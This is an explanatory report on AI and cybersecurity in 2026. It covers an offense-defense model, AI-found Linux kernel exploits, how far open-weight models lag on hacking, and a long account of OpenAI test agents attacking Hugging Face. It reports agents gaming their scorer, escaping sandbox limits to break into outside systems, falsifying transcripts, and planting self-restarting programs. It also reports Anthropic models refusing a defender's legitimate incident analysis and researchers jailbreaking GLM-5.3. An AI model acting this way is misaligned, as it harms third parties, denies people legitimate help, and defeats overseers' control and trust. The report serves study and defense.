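In Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling model, first published in 2019, better search by both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) sets out the model's two premises, that an attacker can use any flaw they have found and the defender has not fixed, and that a system contains a finite number of flaws. When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra searching mostly gives attackers new ways in. Once both search very thoroughly, the defender has already found nearly everything the attacker could find.

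A small version with invented numbers shows the pattern. A program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds a share p of them. Defenders fix a share d of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. Attackers find 100 × p flaws, and each has a chance of p × d of being fixed already, which leaves them with

100 × p × (1 − p × d)

| Share of their finds that defenders fix in time (d) | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% |
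|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| 75% | 9.3 | 31.3 | 29.3 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |

In the top row, attackers do best when search is mediocre, and excellent search puts them back where they started. In the bottom row, their position keeps improving as search improves. The number of usable flaws peaks at p = 1/(2d), so the peak comes at a lower p when defenders fix more. Better search helps defenders only past that peak, which p can pass only if d is above one half, meaning that defenders fix in time more than half of the flaws they find.

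Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* quotes OpenAI's prediction that within a few years the leading models will probably be able to find whatever flaws a project has. That would bring p close to 100 percent and reduce the formula to about 100 × (1 − d), so the result would depend almost entirely on repair.

Glasswing gave the two sides different values of p. If partners find 90 percent of the flaws and fix half of what they find, while attackers still find 10 percent, attackers are left with 5.5 out of every 100 flaws. Once attackers also find 90 percent, they have 49.5. If partners have by then learned to fix 90 percent of what they find in time, attackers have about 17. After the head start ends, it helps only to the extent that people used it to fix flaws, which is why the backlog in open-source projects matters so much.

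The model leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. If attackers and defenders run similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws. With complete overlap and d at one half, attackers who find half the flaws keep 25 of them instead of 37.5. VulnCheck's 1,654 duplicates suggest that overlap is common. Programmers also keep writing new code with new flaws, so the total never stays at 100.

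An intruder also needs only one way in. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that attackers already have more flaws available than they can exploit. Cutting the supply from 25 to 9 may therefore not reduce the number of attacks, which would explain why Mosk saw no fall. Defenders get most of the benefit once usable flaws become scarce.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to every other technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation between kinds of weapon, with missiles likely to favor offense as spending grows.

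### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI tried a nearly exhaustive search on one of the most important programs in the world. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs Android phones and much of the internet's cloud infrastructure, and it has more than 40 million lines of code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the steps:

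1. One group of AI agents picked out the 7 percent of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security.
2. A second group read that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. Others tried to trigger each flaw on isolated machines and succeeded with 1,724 of them, or about 75 percent, in 30 hours.
4. The last group wrote exploits for the most promising ones and ended with working exploits for 948 distinct flaws.

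Each exploit lets an ordinary user of a computer take complete control of it. A stranger on the internet would first need some access to the machine, such as through a stolen password. The exploits are most dangerous on shared servers or as the second stage of a larger break-in.

The run cost $1.2 million in computing, or about $1,280 per exploit. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for an exploit of this kind. The comparison makes the agents look slightly cheaper than they were, because it leaves out the salaries of the people who had to check their work. In an early run the agents claimed 200 successes, but reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different, unknown flaw instead of the one they were supposed to test. This also suggests that the kernel still had many undiscovered flaws.

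The model wrote a patch for every flaw, so drafting fixes was no longer the slow part. Security researchers still reviewed each exploit, patch and severity rating before anything went to the kernel's maintainers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings, with proposed patches, by the time it announced the model on November 5.

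Of the 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown. Help Net Security reports that by the end of the ten-day exercise, 61 had already been patched in the main version of Linux and people were publicly reporting and discussing 299 more. Those add up to 360, the difference between 948 and 588, so it looks as if other people had independently found more than a third of what OpenAI found. If so, only about one in six of those 360 had been fixed in the main version, and attackers could read about the rest.

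The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) repeats a claim that owners had patched everything by November 5, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. The trend may still be good. ITPro quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as writing three days later that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber much as Anthropic had released Mythos, to a small group of vetted customers first, with wider access to follow. It rates the model "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Some security researchers complain that the limits on OpenAI's ordinary tier for defenders leave defenders worse off than criminals, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards stripped out. They are right that the limits restrict people who follow the rules, but how much this hurts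 defenders depends on how good the open-weight models are.

### Organizations that don't install the fixes

All of this concerns the companies that write software. Mosk's data don't include the time customers take to install patches, so they show only part of the patch lag. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls organizations that lag behind on security "trailing-edge organizations," in contrast to large firms willing to pay for the newest defenses.

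More disclosures can make such an organization harder to protect. Suppose a clinic uses all the products of one typical Glasswing partner and takes three months to install updates. Before the launch, the partner published 29 flaws a month, so the clinic had about 87 published but unpatched flaws at any time. With 36 more published each month, it has 195. To get back to 87, the clinic would have to install updates within about 40 days. The flaws existed before they were published, but attackers can use a published patch to find them. Mosk finds that the number of partner flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures.

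Attackers have so far left nearly all the extra flaws alone, perhaps because they lack the staff to use them. Cheap AI could remove that limit. A gang has no reason to spend $20,000 of an expert's time breaking into the computers of a dentist who would pay a $10,000 ransom. If the break-in cost $1,000, the dentist would be worth attacking, and so would thousands of other businesses that had been too small to target. These figures are invented, but an exploit that costs $1,280 to write and works on many machines could have the same effect. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Mythos can exploit systems with weak security, and it recommends ordinary precautions such as regular updates, strict control over who can log in, and good records of network activity.

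Mosk finds that most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in cheap routers and cameras, which criminals hijack by the thousand to form networks they control. The first evidence of an attack on these flaws appears a median of 175 days after they are published, compared with the same day for flaws in the partners' products. The Chinese makers could not use Mythos to look for these flaws, although many of their customers are in other countries and a hijacked router can be used to attack anyone.

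Chinese law is still a reason to keep the makers out. Since 2021 it has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. A router company that ran Mythos on its own code would have to give the ministry a list of unfixed holes in devices around the world, and nobody could be sure that the ministry would use the list only for repairs. Anthropic could search the routers itself and report what it found to the maker, as it does for open-source projects, but the maker would then have to pass the report on to the ministry.

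The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI has announced $1 billion to support the professionals who protect power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. That is ten times what the House pilot would spend. But the money is available to security professionals in OpenAI's program, and a small town's water plant may not employ one.

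## Open-weight models and hacking in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI can choose who uses their strongest hacking models, but their customers' head start ends when another company publishes a model that does the same things, which they can't prevent. Several groups tried to measure this head start in 2026, and most of their estimates fall between four and seven months.

### How far behind the open models are

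Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines scores from many tests. On that index, the best open-weight model available each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026 was on average four months behind the best closed models. This estimate leniently counts an open model as matching a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the runs that simulate errors in the scores. When the researchers required the open model to have a higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

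The real gap could be wider still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the index omits many models that companies keep to themselves. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of that difference may come from outside hosts running the open models badly.

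Epoch AI's figure covers general ability. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The estimate rests on two kinds of test from July. On 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as an Anthropic model that was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

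In a November test, the company Vals counted how many objectives AI models met in two simulated corporate networks. The news agency Mediafax, summarizing a report by WIRED, gives overall scores of 81 percent for an OpenAI model that only vetted partners can use and 73 percent for a DeepSeek model that anyone can download. In the harder scenario, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives (87 percent) and DeepSeek's met 21 (68 percent). The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes the overall scores as averages of the two tests. If each test counted equally, DeepSeek's model must have done slightly better in the easier scenario, meeting about 78 percent of the objectives to OpenAI's 75.

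### Why the estimates differ

Estimates varied most for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced it on August 14 but held back its weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compares it with Mythos Preview. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote a complete exploit for part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos did so in 56. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, so the lag on this test was less than five months.

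Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has asked for limits on Chinese AI companies, so its alarm should be discounted somewhat. But The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also called GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model for hacking, and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index of hacking tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Counting back from August, that would place it level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos.

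Much of this disagreement is about which skill to count. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, never gained full control of its target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. A few weeks later, GLM-5.3 almost matched Mythos at such work. A count of complete exploits would therefore have shown a wide gap in July and a narrow one in August, while an index that averages many skills would have moved much less. DeepSeek's good score at Vals also doesn't show that its models can write exploits. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that one of them, V4.1 Flash, scored zero on Anthropic's exploit tests.

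The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. If a new open-weight model appears every three months and is five months behind at release, the lag grows to nearly eight months by the day before the next release. AISI compares release dates, which gives the smallest lag in the cycle. Epoch AI averages over every day but uses a lenient standard for catching up. Averaging raises its estimate and the lenient standard lowers it, so the similarity between the two organizations' answers is partly a coincidence.

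It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's range narrowed between 2025 and July 2026, but Barry's later figure is near the bottom of the 2025 range and comes from a different test. The newest closed models have meanwhile moved ahead again. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar set.

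### Cheap runs and removable safeguards

Someone using a weaker model can make up for it by paying for more attempts. One attempt at Vals's networks cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so one GPT-6 Sol attempt cost as much as about six to 23 DeepSeek attempts. AISI found a similar spread on one of its simulated networks, where a full-length attempt at the developers' advertised prices cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far.

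Kimi K3 finished AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed model finished it in seven of ten. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times with a model that succeeds one time in ten has a chance of at least one success of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

which is nearly as good as one attempt with the stronger model. This works best where nobody is watching, as in AISI's simulation, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a real network the first nine attempts are nine chances for somebody to notice. A hospital that monitors its logins therefore takes away much of the advantage of a cheap model, but one that doesn't is as exposed as the simulation.

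GLM-5.3 came with safeguards, and in its original form it refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards in 64 percent of attempts by presenting the model with a false role, and in 92 percent with another simple trick. Neither method worked on Anthropic's protected models. They also edited GLM-5.3's weights to suppress refusals, and the modified model refused only 6 percent of requests.

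The remaining obstacle is hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power, so a small gang would probably rent it. The companies that rent out chips would then be among the few who could still notice misuse.

### Black October

People began to call October 2026 "Black October" because so many serious flaws came to light in the second half of the month. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security firm Hacktron, tracked the five incidents that became public between October 16 and 23.

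| What was at risk | Fix or block | Attacks | Known harm by early November |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, the language behind much of the web (two flaws) | October 21 | Yes, with one attempt four days before disclosure | Intruders took over 24 firewalls |
| Brotli, Google's data-compression software | October 21 | Yes, according to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Few public details |
| Plex, software for home media servers (four flaws) | Early August | Yes, from October 17 | Intruders installed currency-mining and proxy software on an unknown number of machines |
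| GitLab, where programmers store code | October 21 | None reported for this flaw | None reported |
| eMudhra, which vouches for websites' identity (eight weak keys) | October 17 | None reported | None confirmed |

The PHP flaws caused the most alarm. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, researchers at the firm Calif built working exploits for them in early August, using OpenAI's models and their own expertise. Google's security company Wiz later found the flaws independently with AI tools. People had identified some of the underlying weaknesses in 2024 but judged them too complicated to use. A Wiz researcher said one of them was impossible for a human attacker to use.

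In *Black October*, Sundararajan recounts that details leaked before the patch was ready and that volunteers did much of the work of finishing it. Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers* quotes the head of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, as counting thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions afterward. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution.

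Nearly all of those attempts seem to have failed. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack by October 24, and Wiz has seen none from start to finish in its own data. The exception is a campaign that another firm, Dream Research, reported on October 26. The attackers combined a PHP flaw with a Linux flaw to take control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, two of them at an organization affiliated with the US government. Hacktron says millions of attempts led to only a few dozen successes because an exploit has to fit the server's exact version and settings, so one that works on one target rarely works on the next.

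AI models that write exploits could remove that protection, so Hacktron's experiment is the most useful evidence about open models in October. Hacktron asked models to adapt the PHP exploit to a new target. The leading closed models took hours, and the open models it tested failed. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow. Dream Research found signs that the intruders had used AI tools but no direct evidence that AI wrote their exploit.

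There is strong evidence that AI found the flaws, but almost no evidence that open-weight models caused the attacks. There is better evidence that criminals used AI of some kind elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* cites a Reuters report that one criminal had used AI agents to attack more than 100 companies, and a Microsoft warning about a hacker who automated attacks on hundreds of organizations with a tool called ARTEX. The newsletter doesn't identify the models used in either campaign. Hindustan Times also reports that AI agents attacked 16 South Korean banks and investment companies.

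The evidence in other cases is weaker. Attackers disrupted refrigeration in French supermarkets that month, but nobody has publicly confirmed that they used AI. Researchers at the firm Claroty then built working exploits for the same refrigeration systems in 28 minutes with about $6 of AI use, which shows only that AI could have done it. Axios had reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, which is evidence only of interest. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* adds that the incidents people grouped under the label differed in kind and date, and that a newly published flaw is not an attack.

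Restricted access probably helped with PHP. Calif had working exploits about eleven weeks before the patch came out, and the open models in Hacktron's test still could not adapt one afterward. If a model like the one Calif used had been free to download in August, criminals could have looked for the same flaws during those eleven weeks. Someone still got the early details, since Amazon recorded an attempted attack on its decoy servers on October 17.

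### Nathan Lambert changes his mind, slightly

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the fear of open-weight hacking models was exaggerated. He wrote that GLM-5.3 was as dangerous as Mythos by every measure, yet more than a month after its release there was little public sign that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more break-ins, speeding up the existing trend rather than causing a new kind of disaster.

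On October 30, Lambert (2026) returned to the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saying that he largely stands by it but is nervous. He now thinks "fine" understates the turbulence, because software companies will have to adopt an expensive new way of working, and he gives more credit to the safety researchers who predicted instability without predicting collapse. He still thinks an exploit is only one step toward harm. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to set up such a site and get people to visit it.

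Lambert deserves credit for making a testable claim, but GLM-5.3's quiet first month is a poor test of what would have happened in April. By the time its weights came out, the Glasswing partners had spent more than four months searching and repairing their software. A leak in April would have reached criminals before any of that work. A month or two is also a short time for criminals to build a business around a new tool. However, Mosk found no fall in attacks on the partners, so the head start may have mattered less than Anthropic hoped.

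Lambert says his view was closer to the idea that open models provide balance. Rayan Krishnan, chief executive of Vals, argues for this balance on economic grounds, saying that low prices also help companies that want to test and protect their own systems. A clinic that could never pay for a security consultant could afford a $3 run. The clinic could also use an open-weight model on site without sending patient data to anyone. Nobody can withdraw such a model, whereas the June ban on Mythos cut off careful users along with everyone else.

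Supporters of open-weight models often cite Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack. Its chief, Clem Delangue, has said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls that overstated. The critic has a point about organizations that are slow to repair things. A cheap model can give a clinic and a criminal the same list of the clinic's weaknesses overnight, but the clinic then has to find the money and staff to fix them.

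### How long systems stand exposed

Whether defenders finish in time depends on the length of Toner's adaptation buffer and on how long a defense takes to install. Suppose a water company needs 12 months to separate its pumps from its office network, and starts on the day a closed model first shows that it can exploit the connection. Its exposure is the installation time minus the buffer:

12 − 7 = 5 months, or 12 − 4 = 8 months

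The company therefore spends either five or eight months vulnerable to anyone who can download the new model, depending on the length of the buffer.

| | Buffer of 4 months | Buffer of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Installation takes 12 months | 8 months exposed | 5 months exposed |
| A restriction adds 3 months to the buffer | 5 | 2 |
| Installation takes 9 months | 5 | 2 |
| Installation takes 6 months | 2 | 0 |

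In this calculation, a month of delay counts the same as a month saved by faster installation. But a restriction has to bind every developer that could publish such a model, while faster installation doesn't require anyone in China to agree.

The two also differ when new abilities keep coming. Suppose a significantly better hacking model appears every four months, each calls for its own 12-month defense, and the buffer is five months. Each ability leaves the company exposed for seven months, so on average it lacks a defense against

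7 / 4 = 1.75

abilities at any time, and it is never fully protected. If it learns to install defenses in six months, it is exposed for only one month in every four. A restriction could achieve the same by stretching the buffer to 11 months, but governments would have to win that delay again for each new model, while the company keeps its faster procedures.

The sum underestimates defenders' exposure in one way, because few of them start on the first day. A company that waits until the open model comes out is exposed for the full 12 months, however long the buffer was. The sum overestimates exposure in another way, because many defenses take much less than a year. Wiz found that the number of vulnerable PHP machines on the open internet fell by about two thirds in the first week after disclosure, although nearly half of the affected organizations still had at least one. For a flaw like that,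 a buffer of months helps defenders find the flaw and prepare the fix, and the rest of the race between attackers and defenders takes days.

### Less time for both sides

Restricting models that write exploits as well as Mythos Preview can no longer work as a lasting policy, because thousands of people may already have GLM-5.3 and nobody can take it back. Hendrycks and colleagues could still defend restrictions on newer models as a way to gain time. But the measured lag already reflects chip export controls and the access limits set by Anthropic and OpenAI, and Z.ai's own precaution added only two weeks.

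The same figures are a problem for people who would rely on resilience. Toner had discussed delays of a year or two, much longer than four to seven months. Congress was still considering the $100 million pilot for infrastructure operators months after Mythos appeared. Anyone who wants to rely on defenses has reason to want a longer delay, even if they expect every restriction to fail eventually.

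One way to gain time would be to make it harder for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones. Axios reported that researchers at the firm Graphistry suggested Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on the answers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without permission. Z.ai did not respond to the claim, which remains unproven. If it is true, closed companies could lengthen their lead without a treaty or a ban by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk. If Z.ai relied on its own research instead, this monitoring would gain little time.

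OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, 2026. If open-weight models continue to lag closed ones by four to seven months, one of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027. A water company that began a 12-month upgrade on the day of the announcement would finish in November 2027.

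## How the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents was detected and stopped

On Saturday, July 11, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They count as rogue agents because nobody had told them to do this, whereas a criminal who downloads an open-weight model still chooses the victim. Both companies have published detailed accounts of how they discovered the attack.

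OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards it applies to customers' models. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

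Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents had already worked out how to get the hidden codes by cheating. But they had read that the automated scorer would also check how they got the codes, so they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about fooling the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

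### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen its agents misbehave several times before Hugging Face noticed anything. OpenAI lists these episodes in its technical report on the incident.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
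| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | An alert after heavy agent traffic had crashed the package store, which agents had also taken over | Staff took the store offline, canceled credentials and fixed the flaw, and the tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Staff investigated and began to shut the tests down |

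By July 8 the agents had found another flaw and were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed the warnings or failed to act on them. The response to the June 27 alert is the hardest to excuse, because the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing and let them continue. Eight days later, other people treated the takeover of the package store as an ordinary security problem and repaired it without dealing with the agents' behavior.

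OpenAI already had monitoring software that reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be right, but OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from this investigation, so catching the same incident is an easy test. The June alert also shows that an alert does little if the person who receives it has no clear duty to stop the run. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

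Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, making it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. These were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, and the agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, but an agent that wanted to deceive a human reviewer could use the same method.

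### How Hugging Face caught the attack

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts through the company's security data to separate real signals from daily noise, and that a combination of these signals revealed the break-in. The company published a fuller report on July 27. According to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several layers of security picked up signs of the attack, but the alerts did not get a high enough priority and nobody connected them while the agents were spreading, so AI helped reveal the intrusion too late to contain it.

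The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of Saturday, July 11. Within 13 hours, they had administrator-level control in several of its computer clusters. The most damaging step required no new flaw, because a shared account had long had far too much access. Hugging Face's security team cut off the network on Monday, July 13, and the agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC, about 45 hours after their first command. To keep them from gaining administrator-level control, the company would have had to respond more than three times as fast, on a Saturday night. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

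Hugging Face also had some luck. Around 01:30 on Sunday a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them unexpectedly. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the shutdown can't have been a response to it. The agents' recorded actions fell from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. By the time Hugging Face locked out the rest, most of the agents had been stopped for a day and a half, and nobody knows how far they would have got if they had kept running.

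The damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to be connected to the tests (reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The agents also copied four private code repositories and many of Hugging Face's own credentials. The company found no tampering with the models and packages that the public downloads.

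The agents were fairly cautious. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face engineer who noticed that the agent ran destructive commands on the company's cloud systems only as simulations. After they were locked out, some agents guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. But others had set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines, so Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines as well as cancel the stolen credentials.

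### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its link to the attack almost by accident. On July 19 it received the alert about its own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them because its intruder had stolen them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). On July 21 OpenAI announced that it was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious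 intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

For a week after the lockout, Hugging Face could not tell whether the break-in came from a criminal, a government or a company's test. Schneier thinks that if the model had been Chinese, the result would have been an international crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that AI-assisted attacks may be hard to trace. The company that developed the attacking model came forward within a day of finding out, which a government might not have done.

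Hugging Face's lockout protected its own systems, but from July 13 to 19 the agents attacked OpenAI's research systems and eventually took administrator control of a cluster there. They were still active when OpenAI began to shut down the tests. Within hours on July 20, staff had removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled the 311 storage areas they used for messages. By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the agents' family of models, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main one. It then found another version from that family still running and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI needed nine days to find every copy, even though it owned the computers and was searching hard.

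### What AI added to the response

The agents left a record of more than 17,000 actions, most of which had failed. Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct the attack and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The company needed to know which credentials to cancel, but the agents had disguised much of what they took, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The AI-assisted analysis decoded the rest.

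To study the attack, Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because they could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone launching one. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, where the stolen credentials would also stay private. This is the best evidence for diffusion, although Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it benefits from that conclusion. The company said that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. An AI company could also have solved the problem by vetting Hugging Face's security team in advance, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for customers of their hacking models. But a small firm that nobody has vetted would need a model it can run without permission.

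The open-weight model explained the attack, while the lockout that ended it consisted of ordinary measures such as canceling credentials and closing network connections.

### Other cases in 2026

Hugging Face was unusual in noticing the intruder on its own. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got around limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the training run. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but the incident came after two months of repairs.

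| Case | When the agents acted | When the developer knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organizations, Anthropic's models | From April | By July 30 | July 30 |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August | September 10 |
| Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face detected it, and told the public on July 16 |
| Outside chatbot, OpenAI's agent | September 20 | By September 25 | By September 25 |

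OpenAI took nine days to learn what its agents had done to Hugging Face. In the Medicare case, at least six weeks passed before the developer knew and at least 12 weeks before the report. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's tests had been going wrong for about three months or more before the public heard. The table probably makes detection look better than it is, because it can include only cases that somebody eventually noticed.

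In AISI's own tests in July, an agent offered malicious code to a software project, and the project's human maintainer rejected it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described incidents involving AISI and the security firm Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. The maintainer could reject the code without knowing that an AI had written it. That defense needs few resources, but it depends on somebody reading every contribution, and the maintainers who received Anthropic's thousands of reports were already short of time.

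In September AISI published results from full simulations, in which no real system was at risk. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that an early version of OpenAI's Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of runs. The attack was of the supply-chain kind, which reaches victims through software they trust. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, did so in 6.3 percent. If runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten goes wrong in this way is

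1 − 0.708¹⁰ ≈ 0.97 for Astra, and 1 − 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 0.48 for Sol

AISI ran the models without OpenAI's usual filters for hacking, so customers should see much lower rates. In a separate test, OpenAI found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup and instructions made a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. But developers often test new models with the protections off, and they start thousands of agents.

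### When the developer has no off switch

The agents in July were trying to get a passing score, not to take over anything, and most of them paid little attention to whether people could see them. Their model ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. The programs they planted at Hugging Face only carried out instructions, and they received no more once OpenAI shut down the models.

This advantage would disappear if the agent ran on hardware its developer did not control, as an open-weight model on rented chips or a stolen copy might. The victim could still do what Hugging Face did, but the agent could come back with new credentials the following week. Somebody would have to find the computers it was running on and persuade their owner to switch them off, and Hugging Face could not even identify the model in its first week of looking.

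OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If they trail by four to seven months, as most of the estimates for hacking suggest, a downloadable model as capable as the July agents would appear between November 2026 and February 2027. It would not necessarily be as persistent, because OpenAI had trained its internal model to be unusually so. Running 700 copies at once would also take many chips, which gives the companies that rent them out a chance to notice.

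This is a good argument for keeping the most capable models on computers that a known company can switch off. But it doesn't support the other assumption of nonproliferation, that a dangerous ability is safe with a few responsible companies. Almost anyone would count OpenAI among those companies, and the attack came from a test it was running to find out how dangerous its models were.

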